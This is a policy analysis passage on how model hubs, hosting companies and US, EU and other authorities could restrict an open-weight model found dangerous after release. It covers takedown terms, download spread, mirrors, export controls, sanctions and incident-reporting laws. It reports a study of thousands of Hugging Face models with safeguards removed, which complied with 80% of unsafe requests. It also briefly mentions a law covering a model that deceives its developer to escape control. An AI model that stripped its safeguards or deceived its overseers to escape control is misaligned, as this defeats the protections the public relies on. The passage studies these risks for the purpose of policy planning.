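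eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, issued the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which applies to "model distribution platforms" that serve Australians. A hub must require its users to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload will generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror" material. It must also keep the right to suspend, restrict or remove a model that someone has used to generate such material.

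Pro-terror material includes material that directly or indirectly instructs people in carrying out a terrorist act, so step-by-step help with a biological attack could fall within the definition. Hugging Face changed its terms to match the standard after the regulator, eSafety, raised concerns in 2025, and it now has to enforce them. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

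This is the closest any hub has to a capability rule, but it would not work well as an emergency power. The hub must enforce it when an uploader breaks the promise to take appropriate steps. A developer that tested its model carefully but missed a danger has arguably kept that promise, so the hub would be allowed to remove the model but not clearly required to. The rule also covers only terrorist instruction. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could be just as alarming without producing anything that meets the definition.

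The clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* also lets Hugging Face act against material outside the listed categories when progress in machine learning creates new problems. Together with the general terms, this gives the company all the authority it needs, but it gives staff no guidance on when a model's abilities would justify using that authority.

On ModelScope, the Chinese government regulates access to models without safeguards, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). It is unclear how ModelScope itself would handle a model that has dangerous abilities but intact safeguards.

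### What hosting companies' contracts allow

Hosting companies have even fewer formalities to observe, because they can change the service they sell. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, may change or discontinue any of its services and promises to notify customers of material changes, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas. The Chinese host SiliconFlow explicitly covers the removal of models in its framework contract for cloud customers, *（Serverless）硅基流动MaaS 云平台合作框架协议*. The customer pays 2,000 yuan in advance for 500 million tokens (the fragments of text by which hosts measure use) and accepts that SiliconFlow may remove models as its business requires. The customer can then use the tokens on the remaining models, and SiliconFlow decides whether they will also work on any new ones.

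These clauses exist so that hosts can retire unpopular models. They would work equally well for dangerous models, because a host that can withdraw a model for commercial reasons does not have to prove that the model is harmful.

The six tests for a response plan give the following result for the two hubs and for these two hosts.

| Test | Hugging Face | GitHub | AWS and SiliconFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
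| Trigger | A report or a "concern"; no capability threshold | A breach of its rules, or an attack under way through GitHub | Any business reason |
| Standard of evidence | None given | Context of the project; a law or court order for government requests | None needed |
| Named decision-maker | A team; no post named | Staff; no post named | None named |
| Contact list | Legal and copyright addresses | Forms for governments, copyright owners and appeals | Customers' contact details |
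| Actions approved in advance | A list, from lower ranking to disabled access | Login requirement, temporary restriction, removal | Withdrawal of a model or service |
| Rehearsal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The hubs do better than the developers on approved actions, because moderators restrict and remove content every day. They do worst on evidence. Staff who can recognise an illegal image may not know whether a claim about virology is true, and the published rules don't specify whose judgement to accept. A hub could easily settle this by agreeing in advance to act on a warning from, for example, any of three named government institutes, and to restore the model if the institute has not confirmed its finding within a fixed period.

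### What download counts measure

Removing a model achieves less when more copies are already in circulation. Hugging Face publishes download counts, and popular models have millions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. At that rate, each day the developer and the hub spent deciding what to do would add about 100,000 downloads. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had reached 38.4 million downloads in total by September 2025.

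The number of people who hold a copy is much smaller than these download counts suggest. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but does not publish how many users made them. As Sokhansanj explains, a program that starts on a fresh cloud machine often downloads the model again, so a company that starts 500 machines a day can account for 500 downloads a day with a single product.

Download counts can also be too low. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Copies that people pass on to each other or get from another hub are not counted. Some repositories have hidden counts. Although the figures are a fair guide to how busy a repository is, they are a poor guide to how many people could misuse the model.

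Researchers can also estimate how far copies have spread by scanning the internet for models that people run on their own machines and have left open to strangers. The scanner sends a harmless query to a large range of addresses and records which machines reply and which model each is running. Unlike download counts, this finds copies in use. However, it misses every machine behind a firewall or password, including those of any careful attacker, and it may count a machine twice if its address changes. Open machines also matter to a takedown because anyone who finds one can use the model without downloading anything.

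### The 8,608 repositories of modified models

The best measurement of how modified models spread comes from Sokhansanj, who studied language models on Hugging Face whose makers appear to have removed or weakened the safeguards. He searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", then removed duplicates and unrelated kinds of model. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. That total excludes about a tenth of the repositories, which had no download figure.

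Modified models make up less than half of one per cent of the models on the hub, and their combined downloads only slightly exceed those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But their number rose in waves after major releases, which suggests that some people routinely modify each new model as it appears. A developer that discovers a danger two months after release should expect modified versions to exist already.

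To check the labels, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five originals. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the originals with 19.2%. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched his own in 99.3% of a sample of 300. Model size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion.

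The study shows that users can easily get around refusals by downloading a different file, but it does not measure how much harm anyone could do with the answers. The requests included election disinformation and breaches of Chinese or European regulations, and a model could score as compliant even if its answer was partial or useless to a criminal.

The count of 8,608 has errors in both directions. The search terms included "roleplay", which will have matched some models built for fiction. The search would also miss modified models with innocent names. Many repositories are repackaged versions of the same model, often in a compressed format for home computers, so the number of distinct modified models is lower.

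The models were also mostly small. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good home computer, and gpt-oss-120b is roughly 15 times larger. Fewer people might modify a dangerous frontier model at first, because fewer have the hardware to do so.

The most useful finding for a hub is that a few accounts do most of the distributing. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the recorded downloads, and 20 accounts for 85.8%. One of them, which appears to belong to a single person, held 1,593 repositories and had 9.2 million downloads. Hugging Face could in principle address most downloads of modified versions by contacting the owners of those 20 accounts, and could do so in an afternoon if it already had the list. Most of them appear to be hobbyists who repackage other people's models in bulk, and many would presumably cooperate. That would still leave the other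 14% of downloads, about six million, spread over nearly 1,300 accounts.

### An illustrative takedown

A simple calculation shows how quickly a takedown loses value. It is only an illustration, and its time constant is assumed, not measured.

Suppose a model's daily downloads fall exponentially from the day of its release, with a time constant of 30 days. If the model would eventually have N downloads, the daily rate on day t is (N/30)e^(−t/30). Adding these up from release to day T gives N(1 − e^(−T/30)) downloads so far. A complete takedown on day T would prevent the remaining share of downloads, e^(−T/30).

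| Day of takedown | Share prevented, 30-day constant | Share prevented, 90-day constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 7 | 79% | 93% |
| 14 | 63% | 86% |
| 32 | 34% | 70% |
| 50 | 19% | 57% |
| 60 | 14% | 51% |

With the 30-day constant, half of downloads occur by day 21. The Firefox experiments on GLM-5.3 appeared about two months after its release, and a takedown at that point would have prevented about 14% of downloads. Delaying a takedown from day 32 to day 50 reduces the share of downloads prevented by 15 percentage points, so about two weeks of improvised discussion between a developer, a hub and a government would make a takedown considerably less effective.

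The second column of percentages shows how much the results depend on the assumption. If businesses build a model into their products, its downloads may stay steady for months, and a late takedown then prevents a much larger share of them. But many of those later downloads are repeat downloads by existing users' machines, so blocking them would break products without keeping the model from anyone new.

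The percentages roughly measure the share of casual users, people who might have downloaded the model out of curiosity or on impulse, who will now find an empty page. Turning away even a fifth of would-be users helps somewhat to limit harms that grow with the number of people who attempt them, such as fraud or unskilled hacking.

A determined attacker needs only one copy. If the attacker downloaded the model in the first week, a takedown on day 32 does not stop them, whatever the formula gives for everyone else. If the attacker has no copy yet, the takedown works only if it leaves no source online. Suppose that 200 copies of the model and its derivatives are online and the hubs remove 95% of them. Ten remain, and a patient attacker will find one in an evening, even though the takedown is a great success by the first measure.

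Some people fall between these two types and become interested only because they hear that the model is dangerous. They have no copy on the day of the announcement, and many lack the skill or persistence to look far for one. A takedown could do the most good against this group if it comes before the announcement. That would be hard to arrange under the present rules, because a Hugging Face report starts a public discussion and GitHub publishes the government requests it grants.

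### Mirrors and file-sharing

Experience with image models suggests that mirrors, which are copies of the files on other sites, appear quickly, although the takedown formula assumes that there are none. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described how users moved thousands of models to Hugging Face after Civitai, a hub for image generators, deleted them. If one hub removes a model before the others do, users have time to copy it to those other hubs, which is a reason for all the hubs to act within the same hour.

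Hubs can automatically block some mirrors by checking each uploaded file's hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint, against a list of banned files. The check is fast and almost never blocks the wrong file, but it catches only exact copies. Further training, compression or conversion to another format changes the hash, and more than half of the modified models in Sokhansanj's study were in a converted format. To recognise altered copies, a hub would have to compare the weights or test how the model behaves, which takes expert time for each suspected copy.

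Removing a model from a file-sharing network is harder still. On BitTorrent, for example, people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. The file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it. Downloading this way is slower and less convenient than using a hub, and a malicious stranger may have tampered with the files. That risk would deter a company, but not a criminal patient enough to check them.

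Because of mirrors, a takedown makes a model slower and less convenient to get, but doesn't prevent people from getting it. The delay can still be useful if others act during it. When a model is good at exploiting a particular kind of software flaw, a week of reduced access gives software makers time to release fixes and their customers time to install them. A week helps much less against a biological danger, for which there may be no equivalent of a software update.

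### Hosted use and the businesses that depend on it

A hosting company, unlike a hub, can cut off people who already use a model. The model runs on the company's machines, so switching it off immediately ends every customer's access through that host. Any records the company has kept of who used the model also give investigators a starting point.

Hosting companies can only partly limit the use of a dangerous model, because each company decides for itself whether to act and the people who use hosted models may not be the most worrying users. Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many hosts, was a version with its safeguards removed. People who want such a version already run it themselves, at home or on rented machines. Those who rent machines still have to get the weights from somewhere, so a takedown by a model hub affects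 them even though a takedown by a hosting company does not.

Hosts have more influence over the largest models, which most individuals cannot run on their own hardware. If the main hosts stopped offering such a model on the same day, the remaining users would be organisations with powerful enough hardware and people willing to rent it from a cloud company that could monitor them. Hosts would keep this influence until someone compressed the model or hardware became cheaper.

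If hosting companies stopped serving a model, ordinary businesses would be affected at once. Their customer-service systems, coding assistants and search tools would fail or switch to another model, which may respond differently to the same instructions and need weeks of testing. A company that runs its own copy would not be affected by the hosts' decision, but a hub's takedown could stop its machines if they download the weights from the hub each time they start. A host that withdraws a popular model on a false alarm would lose customers to one that waited, so every host has a reason not to go first.

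A host can end access to a model in minutes, but its customers may need far longer to replace it. If the host has already identified which customers run hospitals, banks or power grids, it could keep those few connected under close monitoring while they switch, and cut off everyone else the same day.

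## Who could act in the United States

A government order would bind all hosting companies on the same day, so none would have to go first. Several American bodies could order part of a response, but none has a clear general power to make a hub delete a published model because it is dangerous. Emergency agencies have little authority over hubs, and the departments with more authority over companies mostly use it to control foreign trade or punish fraud.

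### How export controls treat published weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 it used these controls against two of Anthropic's closed models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work once weights are public, but only if applied at the right points. The reason is the four steps officials must complete before they can restrict anything.

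1. Coverage. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules start from everything located in the United States and everything of American origin anywhere. A Chinese model on a server in Virginia falls into the first group, and Meta's Muse Spark Open on a laptop in Berlin falls into the second.
2. Publication. The rules then exclude software and technology that someone has published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, this means unclassified material that the public can obtain "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough.
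3. Export. For anything still covered, officials ask whether someone is exporting it. Sending it out of the country by any means is an export. So is showing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export".
4. Licence. Finally, an export needs a licence only if another rule requires one for that item, destination or user.

Most open-weight models are excluded at the second step. Under its current rules, BIS has no jurisdiction over model files once a developer has posted them on a public hub under a permissive licence, even if someone later finds that the model is dangerous.

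The definition is less clear for models with stricter terms. OpenAI's gpt-oss is clearly published, because its licence lets anyone pass it on. But if a developer's licence limits who may receive a copy, or a hub page releases the files only to people the developer approves, the government could argue that the model was never fully published and is still controlled. Oddly, a developer that distributed its model more carefully would then be more exposed to an order than one that gave it to everybody.

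BIS could also change the rule. It already makes exceptions for encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, both of which can remain subject to export controls after someone posts them online. It could write a similar exception for models above some level of capability. A hub might then face requirements like those in the existing encryption rules. For certain products, those rules require a website that offers downloads to check the addresses of most foreign systems that request the file, warn recipients about the controls and get them to acknowledge the warning.

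Such a change could be made quickly. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS issued new controls on computer chips that took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The same rule formally cancelled a January 2025 control, never enforced, on the weights of advanced models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that even that control did not cover published weights, though it did cover some models developed further from them.

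The political obstacles may be greater than the legal ones. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. By the following summer, some officials were suggesting such controls for Chinese open models.

Even a new exception would restrict only exports. An American hub could still send the file to an American user in the United States, because that transfer is not an export. Just Security also argues that export controls on open models do little about domestic misuse. In practice, a hub might withdraw the file from everyone, as Anthropic did in June when it could not sort its users by nationality. The control would then work as a domestic takedown, but only because the hub chose the easier way to comply.

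### What export controls can still reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June and later reversed the decision. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued before the reversal, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. It also warns that if remote use of a model counts as an export, BIS could claim authority over many cloud services.

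A hosting company might therefore receive such a letter about an open-weight model it runs. But the government's case would be weaker than it was against Anthropic, whose weights were private. A host could reply that anyone abroad may lawfully download the same model, so BIS has nothing left to control. The letter would still be useful if the host complied first and argued later, as most large companies probably would.

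Computing power is easier to control than files. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that sell significant amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule could slow the training of a more dangerous successor, but it would do little about a model that is already public, because an attacker needs far less computing to run a model than a company needs to train one.

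The controls may also cover a model's output. Just Security argues that a detailed design for a missile guidance system is equally sensitive whether it comes from a leaked document or a chatbot. On this view, a person who used a published model to produce such a design and sent it abroad could break the law, even though the model was free to download. The rules also forbid Americans to support the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors could use either provision against a person, but neither removes copies of the model.

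### Sanctions and other emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad can block property and forbid transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury uses this law for most of its sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

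Sanctions on a Chinese developer could lead American companies to act within hours, because they take the penalties seriously. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for disguising the origin of cryptocurrency, in August 2022, GitHub took down its code the same day. The following month the Treasury explained that people could still copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it.

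The legal basis is weaker when nobody controls the software. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the parts of Tornado Cash that no one, including its makers, could alter or withdraw. The court held that these parts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. A downloaded model differs in that its developer may still hold copyright and each owner of a copy can delete it. Even so, a hub that wanted to fight an order could cite the ruling as a good precedent.

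The 1977 law also exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films, in any medium. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A hub could argue that weights are informational material too. The government would probably answer that a model does work for its user, as a tool does. It is uncertain which argument would win.

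The Commerce Department has a related power over technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, including China. In June 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, but let existing customers receive updates for about three more months. A similar order could ban American hosts from offering a named Chinese model. This is probably the most direct way for the federal government to reach a hosting company, but the power rests on the same 1977 law and has the same weakness over information.

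None of these powers suits a dangerous American model. To use them against Muse Spark Open or gpt-oss, the government would first have to find a foreign interest in the transaction. It could sanction foreign attackers who used the model, but it would have no obvious basis for ordering an American hub to stop distributing an American company's model to other Americans.

### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against American companies even when there is no foreign connection. It has to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could easily make a case against a developer that advertised a model as safe when its own tests showed otherwise, but it would find it much harder to act against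 one that tested honestly and missed a problem.

Besides imposing fines, the FTC can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models the company had built with its users' pictures. But Everalbum held the models on its own systems. The same order against an open-weight developer would remove the developer's copy and perhaps its hub page, but not the copies held by others.

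The FTC can ask a court for a temporary order within days if it already has the evidence, but its ordinary investigations take months or years. Its powers are better suited to punishing a false safety claim after an emergency than to limiting the emergency.

### The free-speech objection to ordering a takedown

Any order to remove a model would also raise First Amendment questions, because the amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop someone from publishing before a court has decided that the material is unlawful. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections.

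The best argument for treating model weights as speech starts from court rulings on computer code. Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects source code to some degree because programmers express ideas in it. Weights are less obviously expressive, because no one writes or reads the billions of numbers individually. However, a researcher who publishes weights is sharing scientific work that others study.

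The government's best precedent is a 2001 decision about a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A ban on a model that gives serious uplift could be defended on the same grounds. A narrow order about one tested model would have a better chance in court than a ban on a whole class, especially if the government asked a judge to review the order within days.

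*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that American law could make a ban effective. People mostly get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which the government can regulate. MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users.

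As with a voluntary takedown, Peng is right about determined attackers, and MacCarthy is right about casual users and businesses. The comparison with child abuse material overlooks that Congress has made it a crime to possess or distribute that material but has passed no such law about model weights. This difference matters in an emergency because the criminal law leaves a hub in no doubt about what it must do with child abuse material.

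An official can telephone Hugging Face, explain the danger and ask it to remove the file under its own terms. This avoids most of the legal obstacles to compelling removal, because the First Amendment does not prevent a private company from agreeing to a request. But the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not threaten companies in order to suppress someone else's speech. The caller would therefore have to keep the request separate from any talk of export controls or investigations, which is easier with a script that lawyers have already approved.

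### The emergency agencies

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is good at warning people. It publishes alerts, keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are using, and works with software makers and operators of power grids, hospitals and banks. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw or stop using a product, so it could have a dangerous model removed from their computers. It has no such authority over private companies and could only ask a hub to withdraw the model.

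In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI cybersecurity incidents. It explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. The playbook would help if someone tampered with a model's files on a hub, but it is less suited to cases where the model works as its developer built it and the danger comes from how people use it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CISA revise its general incident playbooks to account for AI.

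The FBI investigates crimes, so its strongest powers depend on evidence of one. With a warrant or other court order, it can obtain a hosting company's records, search premises and seize computers. In 2021 a court let it delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers without asking their owners first. That code was a hacker's back door, though, and agents would have a hard time persuading a judge to let them delete a model that someone had lawfully downloaded.

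The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, has a broader coordinating role. A 2003 presidential directive made its secretary the principal federal official for managing domestic emergencies. The directive requires the secretary to coordinate agencies but grants no new authority over private companies. The attorney general kept the lead on criminal investigations of terrorism.

The Department of Health and Human Services would be central to the response if a model gave serious help to someone planning a biological attack. It can declare a public health emergency, which releases money and relaxes some rules for hospitals, and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention can alert laboratories and doctors. Together with the Agriculture Department, it regulates who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. It could also warn companies that make DNA to order to watch for certain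 sequences. Such a warning might do more good than taking the model down, because an attacker who already has a copy still needs the materials.

Under the Biological Incident Annex, the government's plan for biological attacks, the health department leads the medical response and the FBI leads the investigation of a deliberate release. The plan is useful once people are sick or someone has found a suspicious package. But a laboratory's report that an open-weight model can coach a novice through making a virus comes earlier, when there may be no patient, suspect or pathogen.

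### Testing, and what the government built after 2024

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, is the most likely source of an official warning. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. An order of September 2026 tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", but some offices have kept their names. CAISI relies on companies' cooperation for access to closed models. It can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it can't order anybody to withdraw it.

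In 2024 another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had advised the government to prepare for such a finding. It recommended against restricting open weights at that time. Instead, the government should collect evidence about their risks, judge it against thresholds, and be ready to act if a threshold was crossed, possibly by restricting access. NTIA accepted in its *Public Safety* chapter that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. It also judged that no model then available gave help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could find on the internet.

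CAISI now collects the kind of evidence that NTIA wanted in the first part of its advice. In July 2026, for example, it tested Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, began to establish the second part, at least for cyber risks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agencies then had to design a voluntary pre-release review, which *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes as lasting 30 days.

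This review apparently leaves out open-weight models, as MacCarthy observed in August. The omission matters more for open models than it would for closed ones, because the review is the last chance to find a problem while someone still controls the weights. Without a review, the agencies may also have no file on an open model when they receive a warning. CAISI's tests could make up for some of that, but they are separate from the review, and CAISI tested Kimi K3 just days before the planned release.

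Davis Wright Tremaine warns that classification may limit transparency and let the government change the scope of its reviews without public notice. After a model's release, classification could also prevent officials from telling a hub why they want the model taken down. Hugging Face can act on a concern alone, so it might accept an unexplained request from a government it trusted. A host that would lose customers by complying could reasonably want an explanation.

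The June order concerns prevention and defence more than response. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) divides it into stronger cybersecurity, the voluntary review and a direction to the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of existing criminal law, including against people who use AI agents to access data illegally. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order makes Homeland Security partly responsible for protecting government systems. None of these measures sets out a procedure for dealing with an open-weight model found dangerous after release.

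The order also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which operators of critical infrastructure may join voluntarily, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The clearinghouse could still be very useful in an emergency. If researchers found that an open model could exploit a certain kind of flaw, it could bring together the software makers who need to fix it. It would help in a case like the Firefox exploits, but not with a biological danger.

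It is unclear what the government has built for the third part of NTIA's advice, readiness to act. A public plan would connect a test result to a decision, for example by naming the official who receives an alarming result from CAISI and the hubs that the official must call within a day. The agencies may have settled this privately or in classified documents, but if they have not told the hubs, officials and hub staff will have to improvise.

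### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

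The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that they have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Four of the six are among the ten main open-weight developers, so the January standards could usefully require each company to keep a plan for models it can't recall. An auditor could check once a year that the phone numbers in the plan still work. Internal controls, audits and board oversight do not by themselves require any of this. The Accord also does not cover the hubs, the Chinese developers or Mistral, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise may face little more than bad publicity.

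### What developers must report to the states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in 2027, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note, so it would not apply to an incident today. In May, the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill that includes incident reporting.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so outside researchers do not have to rely on the developer to do so.

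Harm done with a downloaded copy of a model could count as a critical safety incident, but only in some circumstances. One kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that the developer's model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law treats making a model available for others to copy and modify as deployment. A mass poisoning planned with expert-level help from an open-weight model would therefore probably qualify, though lawyers might dispute whether the law covers a version that someone else had substantially retrained.

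The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used an open-weight model to write exploits but chose the targets itself, the attack might fall outside this part of the law even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

Another kind of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. That provision fits theft, but the developer of an open-weight model has already made the weights public. A further kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, which is a different problem from a model that follows an attacker's instructions.

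Most importantly, the law requires reports of incidents but not of discoveries. If OpenAI learned that a new fine-tuning method made an open model dangerously good at biology, it would probably not have to report this as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. Warning people before then would do the most good.

The computing threshold excludes many open models as well. OpenAI said training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chip's rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of California's threshold. The threshold applies to each model, so OpenAI's duties for its larger models would not automatically extend to this one.

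RAISE will shorten the deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and announced that large developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Three days is much better than 15 for limiting a model's spread, but the deadline still depends on the developer's own determination, and the developer of an open-weight model may be among the last to know about an incident.

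Neither state could easily settle who acts next. California's emergency office can pass a report to the federal government, but the reporting duty does not require a hub to remove anything.

### Who would lead on the first day

The table lists what each body could order and the closest thing to a plan it has published. "Not established" means it is uncertain whether the body has a plan for a dangerous model in circulation.

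| Body | What it could order | Nearest published plan |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (BIS) | Licences for exports; bans on some technology from foreign adversaries | Not established; current export rules exclude published weights |
| CAISI | Nothing; it tests and advises | Not established |
| CISA | Action by civilian federal agencies | Playbook for sharing information about AI incidents |
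| FBI | Nothing alone; searches and seizures with a court's approval | Roles in cyber and biological attacks |
| Homeland Security | Little beyond its own agencies; it coordinates others | General emergency plans |
| Health and Human Services | Public health measures; controls on pathogens | Biological Incident Annex |
| Treasury | Sanctions where there is a foreign interest | Not established |
| FTC | Remedies for unfair or deceptive practices | Not established |
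| White House | Orders to agencies; emergency economic measures | June order, on testing and defence |

If attackers had already used the model to break into computers, a 2016 presidential directive would make the FBI responsible for pursuing them and Homeland Security, now through CISA, responsible for helping the victims. For a very serious attack, the two would join intelligence officials in a coordination group. The directive's definition of a cyber incident can also include a vulnerability that attackers could exploit, so CISA might start work on evidence from a Firefox-style experiment before anyone had used the method in an attack.

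If someone released a pathogen, the Department of Health and Human Services would lead treatment and disease control, the FBI would lead the investigation, and the Department of Homeland Security would coordinate the wider federal response. These agencies have practised working together on ordinary biological threats. The AI model would be a new element in the investigation. Agents would have to find out quickly which version the attacker had used and who else might have it.

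It is least clear who would lead when a test result is alarming but no attack has occurred. CAISI might have the best evidence, but it has no power to give orders and no duty to lead the other agencies. CISA would be the natural coordinator for a cyber danger because it already warns software makers. For a biological danger, the health department, Homeland Security and the FBI would each have a reasonable claim to lead. The president's National Security Council staff would probably call the agencies together and choose one to lead, which could take hours or days while downloads continued.

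It is also unclear which agency would ask the hubs and hosts to act. CISA has contacts at the technology companies, CAISI understands the model, and BIS can make threats that the other two cannot, although a threat could create a constitutional problem for an otherwise lawful request. An American hub could get three different calls on the first day, or none if each agency assumed another had called.

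## Who could act in Europe, Britain and China, and between governments

In the European Union, at least, it is clear that the European Commission should decide how to respond. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task and include all the large open-weight models discussed so far. National regulators enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules for these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It does so through its AI Office.

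### How an open model loses its exemption

The Act has looser rules for some open models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, excuses developers of open-source models from writing the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could do widespread damage, for example to public health or security.

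The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is harmless. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds such as its abilities, autonomy or number of users. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

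Public figures often don't settle whether a model is above the threshold. The earlier estimate for gpt-oss-120b, about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, is just below it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 could be on either side. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses the same share of them at a time as Moonshot's earlier K2, about 3.2%, then N is about 90 billion. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, would take 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 30 trillion would take 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above. In an emergency, the Commission might therefore have to designate a model before it could use its strongest powers.

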